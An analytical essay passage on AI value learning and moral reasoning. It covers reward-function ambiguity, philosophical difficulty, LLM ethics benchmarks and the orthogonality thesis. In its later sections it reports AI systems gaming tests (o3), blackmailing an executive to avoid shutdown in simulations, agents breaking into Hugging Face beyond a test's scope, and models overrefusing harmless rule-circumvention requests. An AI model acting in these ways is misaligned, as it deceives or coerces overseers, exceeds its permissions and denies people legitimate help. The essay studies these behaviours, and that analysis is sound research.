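Even if somebody found a much shorter way to write the doctor's account, reversing both the planner and the reward function would produce an opposite account that predicts exactly the same behavior. In the reversed account, the man wants to avoid everything he wanted in the original. Its program is only a few characters longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible theory of what people want from its exact opposite.

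The mirror-image argument is very strong because it requires only a programming language that can express a reversal briefly, as any ordinary language can. Someone could invent a language that expressed the correct account of human wants in a single character, but they would have to know that account first.

Armstrong and Mindermann have a weaker case for the claim that the sensible account is longer than the others, which they call a conjecture. Their evidence is that human error is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human wants would have to include the strength of this effect for each person and product. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people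 disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known gambling puzzle, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A list of someone's mistakes therefore also contains information about what its writer considers a mistake.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to do better. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that similar pairs still rank near the top if the measure also counts how long the program takes to run. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three smokers in the table, but somebody could get around this by combining the indifferent and rational pairs, using one in some situations and the other in the rest.

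### Christiano's easy problem

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a related worry that doesn't depend on a theorem. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because real observers have far less to work with, and he thinks it remains wide open.

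Engineers normally improve a model by making it more accurate. But as Christiano points out, a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine do what that person would do. That may be enough for a machine meant to copy an expert surgeon. To make better decisions than the surgeon, the machine needs a model of her mistakes, so that it knows which parts of her behaviour not to copy. More accurate prediction doesn't supply that model, because her mistakes are as much a part of the behaviour being predicted as her good decisions.

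Many methods for inferring people's values from their behavior treat mistakes as random noise around good decisions. A common version, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If a smoker lights up in 95 breaks out of 100, the odds are 19 to 1, so the method estimates that the reward of smoking is about 2.9 points higher for him than that of not smoking (the natural logarithm of 19). If he is an addict who wishes he could stop, that estimate is wrong, and observing 10,000 breaks at the same rate would only make the method more confident in it.

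Christiano doubts that a realistic model of human error would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Evolution shaped our decisions, so the most principled answer to what the brain is trying to achieve might be "reproductive success", which few people would want a superintelligence to pursue on their behalf. He grants that simple models of error work well enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that progress in cognitive science might show that the question of what the brain is trying to achieve wasn't well defined. In that case, there would be no fact about what the smoker really wants, but a superintelligence would still have to decide whether to give him cigarettes.

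### Which assumptions would work?

To choose between the smokers, an observer has to assume something about how people plan or what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone. For example, we might assume that what a man does long before he is tempted is better evidence of what he wants than what he does with a cigarette in front of him. If he leaves his wallet at home so that he can't buy cigarettes, this assumption favours the doctor's account.

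Looking inside the person's brain may also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a poker hand that only one pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting as though he has that pair. Alice matches his bet. She may want to win his money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has the pair. If we could read the program her brain was running and saw that it calculated the odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But the parts of a brain aren't labeled, so we would first need to know that the part of the program we took for "odds" really represented odds.

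Most recent work assumes that people plan in a certain way and asks what their behaviour then reveals. Even this leaves some ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that we can add a term to the reward function without changing the person's behaviour:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here s is the present situation, a is the action, s′ is the next situation and β is the discount for delay. Φ gives each situation any number we like, and E is the average over what might happen next. If Φ is 5 for being in the break room and 0 for being anywhere else, the smoker gains about five points by going in and loses them by coming out. These cancel, so he has no reason to act differently, and no amount of data will show whether the points are there.

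This ambiguity is easier to remove than the one about planners. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that an observer can recover someone's rewards, up to a constant, by watching them in two environments where actions have sufficiently different results. But the proof assumes the observer knows how the person plans. The theory that the smoker is anti-rational fits his behavior in two environments as well as it does in one. The observer also needs to know what the person believes, because a man who thinks smoking cures his cough may buy the same cigarettes as a man who enjoys them.

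People are often still learning how to get what they want, which makes their preferences harder to infer from their behavior. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers learners whose average regret becomes negligible over time, and shows that in general an observer can find out only which action they prefer in each situation. For example, the observer can't tell whether a patient's second choice is nearly as good as her first or would ruin her life. The paper gets stronger guarantees by assuming Boltzmann rationality, but notes that perfectly Boltzmann-rational people would have to know the exact value of every action.

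*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) acknowledges that the exact reward function may be impossible to recover, and aims to find one that would make a player respond to others in roughly the same way as the exact one. That would be enough to predict a rival's next move, but not enough for the doctor, because the rational and anti-rational smokers respond to everything in the same way.

### Couldn't the machine just ask?

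People work out what other people want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this objection to their argument and conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that go beyond simplicity. If so, a machine could use the same assumptions, and might learn them from what people write about each other, such as the many accounts of smokers who want to quit.

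This is a good reply to the theorem, which concerns an observer that relies only on behaviour and a preference for simplicity. A machine that interpreted people as we do would dismiss the anti-rational smoker as quickly as we did. But it would also learn whatever mistakes we share. If nearly everyone in a city thinks that refusing an operation is a sign of fear, a machine that learns from them how to interpret patients will interpret refusals the same way.

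In the theorem, speech is just another kind of behaviour, so an anti-rational smoker might say "I wish I could stop" because he wants to carry on. What people say seems to be better evidence of their values than what they choose, but it helps only if we assume that they usually mean it. Davidson thought that nobody could interpret a speaker at all without this assumption, so it is a modest one. It does need exceptions, since with his doctor in the room a smoker may say he wants to stop when he doesn't.

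A machine can also ask about whatever its evidence leaves open. It could ask the patient who refused an operation whether he was frightened or wanted the decision to be his, and whether he would want the doctors to overrule him if he was frightened. Asking would resolve many cases that behaviour leaves ambiguous, and it is much faster than watching him for a year. But people's answers can depend on things as trivial as the order of the questions. A superintelligence could predict the answer to each version of its questions, but it would still have to decide which version to ask.

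When the machine can't tell what someone wants, it might leave the choice to them. A reader of Christiano's essay suggested something like this, even though it would predictably satisfy people's preferences less well. Leaving the choice to people is also a normative assumption, but errors made under it would probably do less damage. A machine that was confident it understood our mistakes would have a reason to take the choice away from us. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control from them. The hospital system that thinks refusals come from fear might reason this way.

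### Wei Dai on philosophical difficulty

Some questions about values are philosophical, such as which of our second thoughts count as improvements and whether a frightened man's refusal should stand. Superintelligence might not help much with these. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Wei Dai (2019) argues that a good long-term future depends on correctly answering many such questions, which people find hard. Dai fears that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy, so that people will have to make enormous decisions before they understand them.

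His main reason is that an AI system working on science or engineering can check its ideas against experiments, simulations and results in the world, while philosophy has no similar checks. Developers can therefore train a system much harder on technical problems before it goes badly wrong. They also have more reason to, because customers pay more for technical ability. A hospital's AI system might invent a cure for a cancer and still be no better than the hospital's ethicists at judging whether a small risk of death outweighs a patient's refusal.

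In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compares philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end an argument. In philosophy, someone may always have another objection, and nobody can be sure the present answer is final. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, judging them, and revising how one does both in light of earlier arguments. A machine might learn from examples how to judge ideas, but it would have few examples of people proposing good new ones, and it couldn't observe the changes in a philosopher's mind.

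Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He expected AI to have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as people, because developers would create it by a process similar to the one that produced people. He thought that people are barely able to do philosophy, so AI may have more room to improve there than in technology, and the gap between its abilities in the two might even shrink. He also argued that AI can learn from plenty of philosophical writing, while experiments are slow and produce little data. Dai answered that there are far more scientific papers than philosophical ones, and that even a few experiments help keep a system on course. Shah thought this seemed right for systems that learn to do the work directly, but was less sure about systems that work through human reasoning.

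Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, argues that general reasoning ability carries over. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, not for true philosophical beliefs, but this favoured a general ability to reason, and their descendants could do some philosophy. Training a superintelligence on problems with checkable answers might have the same side effect. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes a view that would support this. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and that it is much less distinctive than many philosophers think. The more its methods resemble those of mathematics, the more training in mathematics should help a system do philosophy.

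Dai's argument is compatible with some predictions that AI will speed up philosophy. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros think that AI is likely to speed up philosophy significantly and could affect it as much as the invention of writing did. But if AI made philosophy ten times as fast and technology a hundred times as fast, philosophers would have a hundred times as much new technology to consider each year and would get only ten times as much philosophy done.

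Bentham's Bulldog is also cautious about how much a system's moral beliefs would improve with better reasoning. Better reasoning might only make its beliefs fit together, so a system that started from bad moral intuitions would end up with a consistent set of bad moral beliefs. On the other hand, some human intuitions are bad because we can't imagine large numbers properly, and a superintelligence might not have that problem. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and that even if it failed, the AI would probably get closer to them than people do.

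One method he discusses is a ladder, in which philosophers train a system somewhat better than themselves, which then trains a better one, and so on. This could work because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. But the judges at each step may reward arguments that are merely persuasive. If the chance of this were 5% at each step, the chance that it would happen at least once in ten steps would be about 40%. Judges might also mark down anything that seemed strange to them. A philosopher in 1700, for example, might have rejected a system for saying that women should vote. In its list of topics for an interview on the subject, the research organisation Forethought raises the worry that rejecting "weird" moral conclusions could lock in something mediocre.

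Carl Shulman has proposed using questions whose answers can be checked to choose a method for answering those whose answers can't. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would test all the systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the best performer the philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is arguably the most promising plan. It would at least expose methods that are bad at everything.

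Two AI systems might differ only in whether they give weight to a patient's refusal even when respecting it would lead to deaths. This difference would never affect a proof or a weather forecast, so tests of those would give both systems the same score. Somebody would have to choose between them by deciding whether patients ought to have a say.

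## What do present AI systems show?

If someone asks a language model whether a surgeon may remove a growth that the patient hasn't mentioned, the answer will probably be that the surgeon should ask first unless there is an emergency. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that sensible answers like this from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, should make some people less pessimistic about giving machines human values.

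### A judge that anyone can consult

Barnett was writing about the problem of specifying values, which means producing something that takes any outcome and returns how good people would think it is. He read several writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as saying that this would be hard, and that making a machine pursue the result would be a further difficulty. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares described the scene in the Disney film Fantasia where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic for fictional AI. One difficulty, he said, was that the goal Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about. When asked, GPT-4 identifies flooding the room as a bad way to fill a cauldron, without needing a list of those things.

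Barnett distinguished understanding values from making that understanding available to others. A hospital system might know exactly what its patients want but lie about it or stay silent, so nobody else could use what it knew. GPT-4 gives its judgements in plain language, and Barnett thought they were nearly as good as an ordinary person's. He expected that engineers would soon be able to describe an outcome to a similar model and use its answer as a score. The makers of the smile counter had to write their scoring rule before the machine understood people, but a hospital could have a language model read every plan and reject those with operations that nobody had agreed to. Barnett added that having such a score wouldn't make a machine care about it. He also said he wasn't accusing anyone of predicting that a superintelligence would misunderstand people.

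Yudkowsky replied mostly to that accusation. He wrote that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into a machine's preferences, and that their complexity matters because it means there is more to get in. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would need good bearings, but better bearings are no reason to expect that anyone will build one.

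Part of the argument was about an old story, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which a device called the Outcome Pump makes whatever outcome its user specifies more likely. A man in a wheelchair uses it to get his mother out of a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so he tells it to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Every rule he adds leaves out something else he cares about, such as her health, her state of mind or the family dog. In a note from May 2024, Yudkowsky complains that people misrepresent the story as a claim that superintelligences would struggle to understand human values. He points out that the device isn't an AI and that the story concerns how much a machine's goals would have to include, not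 how much the machine could predict.

Both the note and part of Barnett's argument fit the story. The son fails because he can't get his judgements into the device, but a device that could consult GPT-4 would infer, without a special rule, that he doesn't want his mother thrown into the sky.

Soares doubted that this would be enough. He wrote that it is easy to know you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, and that the hard part is finding concepts that remain good guides when something very powerful optimises for them. Suppose a language model wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000. If a planner shows it ten bad plans, there is about a 1% chance that any will get through. If a more powerful planner searches a million bad plans, about a thousand will get through at the same error rate, and the planner will pick whichever of them scores highest by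 its own goal.

Barnett thought that GPT-4 grasped much subtler moral points than the one about the ambulance, and asked Soares to name something people could do that models still couldn't do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text written before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to invent anything like coherent extrapolated volition, but he granted that careful enough people could specify values indirectly, by telling a machine to pursue what people would want instead of listing it. He thought most of the difficulty lay in getting a powerful machine to pursue any chosen goal.

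Another participant objected that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" would also be a short description of human values, and that nobody thinks this instruction would make a superintelligence safe. The reply was that a stranger would be too slow and wouldn't know what the plan was about, while a language model inside the machine could follow all of its reasoning. This is a real advantage, but the machine would still need a reason to act on the model's answer.

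Another commenter argued that a better world model makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose that, given what a machine already knows, it takes 120 bits to specify what people value and 100 bits to specify what makes them press a thumbs-up button. If training favours simpler goals, and each extra bit halves a goal's chances, the thumbs-up goal is about a million times as likely as the intended one. A better world model might reduce these figures to 40 and 20, but the odds would stay the same because the difference would still be 20 bits. Nobody has measured such figures for a real model, and the difference might shrink as models improve.

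Barnett seems right about the order of events. Bensinger had argued that programmers would need to write a machine's goal before it understood much about people, and one of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted in the discussion that they hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early. That doesn't settle whether good judgements lead to good conduct. One participant asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Another thought that present models do care about our preferences in some sense, and that the hard part is making a much more powerful system care reliably. Tests of present models can show how good their judgements are and whether the models act on them.

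### Picking out what matters

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with members of the public. Each model read twelve short moral stories from published research. For each story, it had to identify the features that mattered morally, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else it would need to know. The researchers gave the same tasks to 22 people and kept the best human answer to each story. They then asked 590 other people to choose the better of two answers, without telling them who had written each one.

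None of the models did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four. But the differences were small. In the task of identifying what mattered, the estimates imply that people would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used twelve stories from an unpublished collection, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Morally loaded words were removed, and the models had to find the important features among irrelevant details. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at this task, though all six still matched the public at giving reasons and drawing conclusions. People would have preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to the human ones about 41% of the time, down from about 53% in the first experiment.

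When a story mentions an unsigned consent form, the reader can easily spot the moral issue. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests overstate the models' ability by including such clues. But the new stories were unfamiliar as well as having moral clues that were harder to find, so we can't tell which difference caused the drop in performance. The style of the answers may also have influenced the judges. In the second experiment, the judges rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than the public's. Perhaps expertise doesn't help much with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps ordinary judges can't recognise it, in which case they may have misjudged the models too.

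Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on this study, now thinks that models have largely overcome the problem. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he describes a larger test in which his group gave models 1,000 stories with and without distractions, such as irrelevant details or a surrounding conversation. The models identified mostly the same moral features both times. One weak model, with only half a billion parameters, did very badly, so the test can detect at least severe failures. But the test compares a model's answers with its own earlier answers, so a model that failed to notice the missing consent form both times would pass.

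A comparison with expert ethicists avoids this problem. For the MoReBench test, researchers at New York University and the company Scale AI collected 1,000 moral cases and had philosophers write a detailed marking scheme for each. The best models earned about 60 to 70% of the marks. Lazar's group objected that nobody knew what a person would have scored, because the philosophers had written marking schemes while the models had written analyses. When the group asked models to write marking schemes too, the models scored up to 89% against the philosophers' schemes.

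Some of the lost marks came from vague criteria. Suppose a model meets seven of a scheme's ten criteria. If one of the other three is too vague to judge, removing it raises the score from 70% to 78% without any change in the model. When Lazar and his colleagues tightened the philosophers' schemes, the models' scores improved significantly. Lazar concludes that moral reasoning about single written cases is "either solved or solvable".

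That is plausible for cases that somebody has already put into words. But a hospital system would have to notice that there was a moral question from a scan, an operating list and a half-completed form. Lazar's group has begun testing models on first-person video and has labelled 190 clips, but it has no human scores to compare with the models'.

Models do less well when their judgements have to fit together. Another of the group's tests used 100 sets of seven statements in which one feature steadily increases. For example, a hospital might save one patient, then two, and so on up to seven. The researchers had each model choose between every statement and 30 unrelated ones, 20 times per pair. If a model rates saving three patients above saving two, it should choose saving three over, say, a new public park at least as often as it chooses saving two over the park. The best models scored between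 70 and 80% for this coherence. One model that hadn't yet been trained to act as an assistant scored 10%.

The models ranked the statements within each set correctly about 97% of the time, so they could usually identify the better statement but didn't apply that judgment consistently. They were also more coherent about subjects close to their alignment training. Lazar suspects that this training gives a model a stable character that doesn't extend far beyond the subjects it covered, but his group hasn't tested this yet. If he is right, a model could make stable judgments about consent and almost none about a new situation that a superintelligence created.

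### Good answers for the wrong reasons

Kilov and colleagues argue that predicting moral verdicts is different from reasoning well about morality. They give the example of a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to arithmetic questions. It would also repeat their mistakes, such as believing that division always makes numbers smaller. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar likewise argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests may not assess moral reasoning adequately.

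Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed a remedy in Nature in 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), a university publication, explains the proposal with help from one of them, the philosopher Joshua May. The researchers distinguish moral performance, which means giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. According to Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, the paper uses "facsimile problem" for the possibility that answers merely mirror patterns in the training data.

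A model has probably read most published moral questions and the discussions of them, so the researchers want new questions that it can't answer by recalling a familiar case. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother, and a system that matched it to the nearest common story might easily get it wrong. They also want testers to repeat each question with different wording and formats. In one case they cite, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief reply in their own words.

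Testers would also change the details of each case, some of which matter morally and some of which don't. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, so a competent system's answer should depend on whether there is a party but not on which day you lie. In the hospital case, we could change whether the patient agreed, whether he was conscious, whether he would die without the operation, and which day of the week it was, which makes 56 versions. A system that had only memorised "never operate without consent" would wrongly leave an unconscious man to die after a car crash in all seven versions, one for each day of the week, where he hadn't agreed beforehand.

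This is a better test of understanding than asking which answers people like. UAB Reporter says many people prefer AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the New York Times's ethics column, but May doesn't think present systems have moral competence. He thinks future ones might. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* found that people rated a language model's answers higher in quality than human answers, and that the gap was larger for moral wrongs, such as harming someone, than for breaches of convention. But ratings of the model's explanations don't show whether it can distinguish the two, which Blair's psychopathic offenders failed to do.

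A system that passed every test in the proposal might still not care about the people in the cases, since a con man could also base his answers on the right features.

### Whose judgement, and which mistakes?

A model can learn one group's values and apply them to everyone. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes earlier research on Delphi, a language model with further training on five collections of moral judgements. Delphi's moral principles resembled those of liberal Western societies and put autonomy above community and divinity. A hospital system with this bias would have protected the man with the growth on his neck. But it might also treat a woman who wanted her sons to decide about her operation as being under their control, when she simply considered this normal. According to the Nature proposal, testing for such problems may require an international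 effort to develop separate tests for different cultures.

Training a model to please people can cause a different error. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that models which learn to match their users' beliefs start to favor appealing answers over true ones. If a surgeon and his patient each asked such a system whether he had been right to operate, they could get different answers. The system would be good at detecting what each of them valued, but its answers wouldn't be useful to either of them.

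Models also exaggerate some human biases. People often judge harm caused by acting more harshly than harm allowed by doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that this bias was stronger in models than in the people they studied. Most of the models also had a bias towards answering "no", which people didn't share. A model with this bias might say no when asked whether the hospital should operate, and no again when asked whether the hospital should refrain from operating. Someone who asked only one of these questions would get clear advice and have no reason to suspect that the wording had determined it.

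Their evidence suggested that these biases came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Such training could produce a gap limited to ethics, but the bias towards "no" may not be limited to moral questions.

Training can also make a model apply a good rule too widely. Lazar and his colleagues asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, in cases where helping wouldn't harm anyone. For comparison, they included requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at high and nearly equal rates. xAI's Grok hardly distinguished between them either, but was far more willing to help. Claude and Google's Gemini did noticeably better. Lazar blames the models' training rather than their abilities. If he is right, a GPT model might be able to explain why a rule is absurd and still refuse to help anyone break it.

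### Breaking a rule they can state

In the summer of 2025, two organisations published examples of models that acted against what people wanted and could say so. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that some models had gamed its tests, getting high scores without doing the work the tests were meant to measure. METR asked one of them, OpenAI's o3, ten times whether this matched the user's wishes, and o3 said no every time.

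Ten answers is a small sample, but a model that said no only 74% of the time would say it ten times in a row in only about one in twenty attempts. So o3 could reliably recognise that its conduct was not what the user wanted, which makes ignorance a poor explanation. But METR asked only after o3 had gamed the test, so the answers don't show that o3 considered the user's wishes at the time. Similarly, a student who copies an essay and later agrees that this was cheating may have known it all along, or may have thought about it only when the teacher asked. o3 might have given the same verdict on another model's work.

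Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) placed 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive was going to shut it down and found an embarrassing secret about him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Before acting, some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical, but they did it anyway. Instructions not to do such things reduced the rate but didn't bring it to zero.

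The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few alternatives, and they knew of no similar case in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was probably a test. This suggests that the models weren't just continuing a story the way they had learned from fiction, where someone who discovers a secret like this usually uses it. If that were the whole explanation, we would expect at least as much blackmail when a model realised that the scenario wasn't real. Claude may have behaved better when it suspected that people were watching, or the two groups of runs may have differed in some other way. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what actually determined its choice.

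A more recent incident caused damage outside a simulation. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers.

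This resembles the smile counter more than a burglar. An agent that wants to know what the scorer rewards may be trying to find out what counts as success, which is sensible, but it is studying the scorer when it could be considering what the people who built the test wanted. We can't tell from the motive whether the agents knew they lacked permission to do this. Some of them might have believed that anything they could reach was part of the test.

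### Which hospital system do they resemble?

Several of these results fit more than one of the four hospital systems.

| Result | Closest condition | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing what mattered in unfamiliar stories | Ignorance | Judges disliked the style of the answers |
| Applying Western priorities to everyone | Ignorance | The model is repeating the answers its training favoured |
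| Answering "no" to opposite questions | Domain-limited irrationality | A habit that affects all subjects |
| Incoherent choices far from alignment training | Domain-limited irrationality | No settled preferences about those subjects |
| Enforcing absurd rules | Indifference to whether the rule is just | A trained habit of refusing |
| Gaming a test and admitting it afterwards | Indifference | The model considered the user's wishes only when asked |
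| Blackmail after calling it unethical | Indifference or weakness of will | The model was playing a part |
| Breaking into Hugging Face | Indifference | The agents thought the test allowed it |

The blackmail result has two entries because we can't tell from the models' words what they meant by "unethical". If a model was reporting what people think of blackmail, it was like the indifferent hospital system. If it was making its own judgement, it showed weakness of will.

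Neither these examples nor the earlier experiments on emergent misalignment and implanted beliefs provide a clear case of disagreement. A bare refusal, or a standard sentence about following policy, doesn't reveal any view about why people should obey an absurd rule, even though a model that defended the rule might look like a dissenter.

People also disagree about how much we can infer from any of this about a superintelligence. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a system which acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. Its values might lead it to act humanely in training but very differently once it has far more options. Conservationists, for instance, might remove the parasites from nature if they could, and an AI that liked preserving humans might want to alter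 us too.

This is a good reason not to treat polite answers as a guarantee. But if good behaviour now is weak evidence about a superintelligence, misbehaviour now should also be weaker evidence than it seems, though still somewhat more informative than good behaviour. A hospital whose system ignores refusals during a trial has learned that the system's training failed under fairly easy conditions, whereas a hospital whose system respects every refusal still doesn't know what it would do with more power.

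### Always wrong or sometimes wrong

In the simulated company, Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed the executive when it thought he was real and usually didn't when it thought he wasn't. An engineer correcting a system would want to know whether it makes the same mistake every time or different ones. Statisticians measure the first with bias, the difference between the system's average answer and the right answer, and the second with variance, which measures how far its answers spread around their average. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance.

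Suppose that, on some scale, a patient's refusal deserves a weight of 10, and we ask three hospital systems for the weight many times.

| System | Its answers | Bias squared | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always 6 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Erratic | 6 half the time, 14 half the time | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Mixed | 5 half the time, 9 half the time | 9 | 4 | 13 |

The steady and erratic systems are equally inaccurate on average, but the erratic one is much easier to improve. If the hospital runs it 16 times and averages the results, its expected squared error falls from 16 to 1. Averaging doesn't reduce the steady system's error, just as hiring more raters didn't help when a charming apology swayed them all. Only the steady and mixed systems persistently undervalue what patients say.

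In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction to language models on tasks including science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. They call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence", which is 0% for the steady system, 100% for the erratic one and about 31% for the mixed one. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they often weren't, and in some settings they were less coherent. The researchers suggest that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

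If this continues, it counts somewhat against a superintelligence being reliably wrong about human values and nothing else. But an accident in a hospital can still kill people, and a system whose errors come mostly from variance can still have a serious bias. For example, if variance accounts for 900 of a system's total error of 1,000, the remaining 100 is bias, which is more than the bias of a steady system with a total error of 16.

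The measure can also make a regular fault look random. Suppose a system should never operate without consent but does so in a proportion p of cases. If we count each such operation as 1 and everything else as 0, the bias squared is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to p, so variance makes up 1 − p of the total. That share is 4% at the 96% blackmail rate and 93.5% at a rate of 6.5%. Any rare fault will therefore look mostly random if we count only how often it happens, whatever its cause.

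The system might ignore consent in every hospital case that arrives as a row in the operating schedule, and in no others. If one in ten cases arrives that way, the system goes wrong 10% of the time, and 90% of the error appears to come from variance when it is calculated across all cases. Repeating each case many times would show that none of the error is random, because the cases from the schedule go wrong every time and the others never do. Hägele and colleagues avoided this mistake by measuring variance over repeated attempts at the same problem.

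Repetition would help less with an agent that has a stable aim and many ways to pursue it. An agent that aims for a high score might alter the test on one run, copy an old answer on the next and flatter the grader on the third. Its actions would vary so much that an engineer comparing them step by step could conclude that it had no consistent aim. To find the bias, the engineer would have to compare what each run achieved.

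## Would such a system count as generally intelligent?

Suppose the hospital's engineers have tested their system for years. It plans, predicts and does medical research better than any person, but it still operates on patients without asking. One engineer says that a machine with such a gap can't be generally intelligent. Another says that it obviously is, since it has just cured two diseases. They may agree about everything the system does and disagree only about what "intelligent" means. But that meaning matters to the best-known argument for fearing superintelligence, because two philosophers think the meaning of "intelligence" changes halfway through the argument.

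### One word in two premises

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk, which means that it could lead to human extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is that a superintelligence would escape human control. People expect this because they picture a mind like ours with more of every ability, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom stated for skill at finding means to a given goal, or what Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence. Because "intelligence"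 changes meaning between the premises, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from them.

A defender might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, which can serve bad goals as well as good ones. Müller and Cannon point out that the thesis would then cover only the instrumental part, and the rest of the machine's intelligence might still affect its goals.

Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. They think anyone who expects a superintelligence to be less capable of this than a person needs substantial new arguments.

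If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Programs already play chess and Go far better than people, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world outside the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to consider things like its electricity supply or its opponent's fears. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, where a frame is whatever a system treats as relevant to its problem. An adult playing chess with a child widens the frame when she loses on purpose because she realises the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon take this ability to be a mark of general intelligence, so a machine that had it should also be able to reflect on its goals.

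### What a Go player may think

To make the difficulty vivid, Müller and Cannon imagine a massively improved Go program and list fourteen thoughts. People who fear superintelligence expect the program to have four of them but not the other ten. These are some of the thoughts, slightly reworded:

| Supposedly accessible | Supposedly inaccessible |
|---|---|
| I can win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
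| I can't win if someone turns me off | Some things are more important than my winning at Go |
| The more I dominate the world, the better my chances | World domination may involve suffering and violate people's rights |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal |

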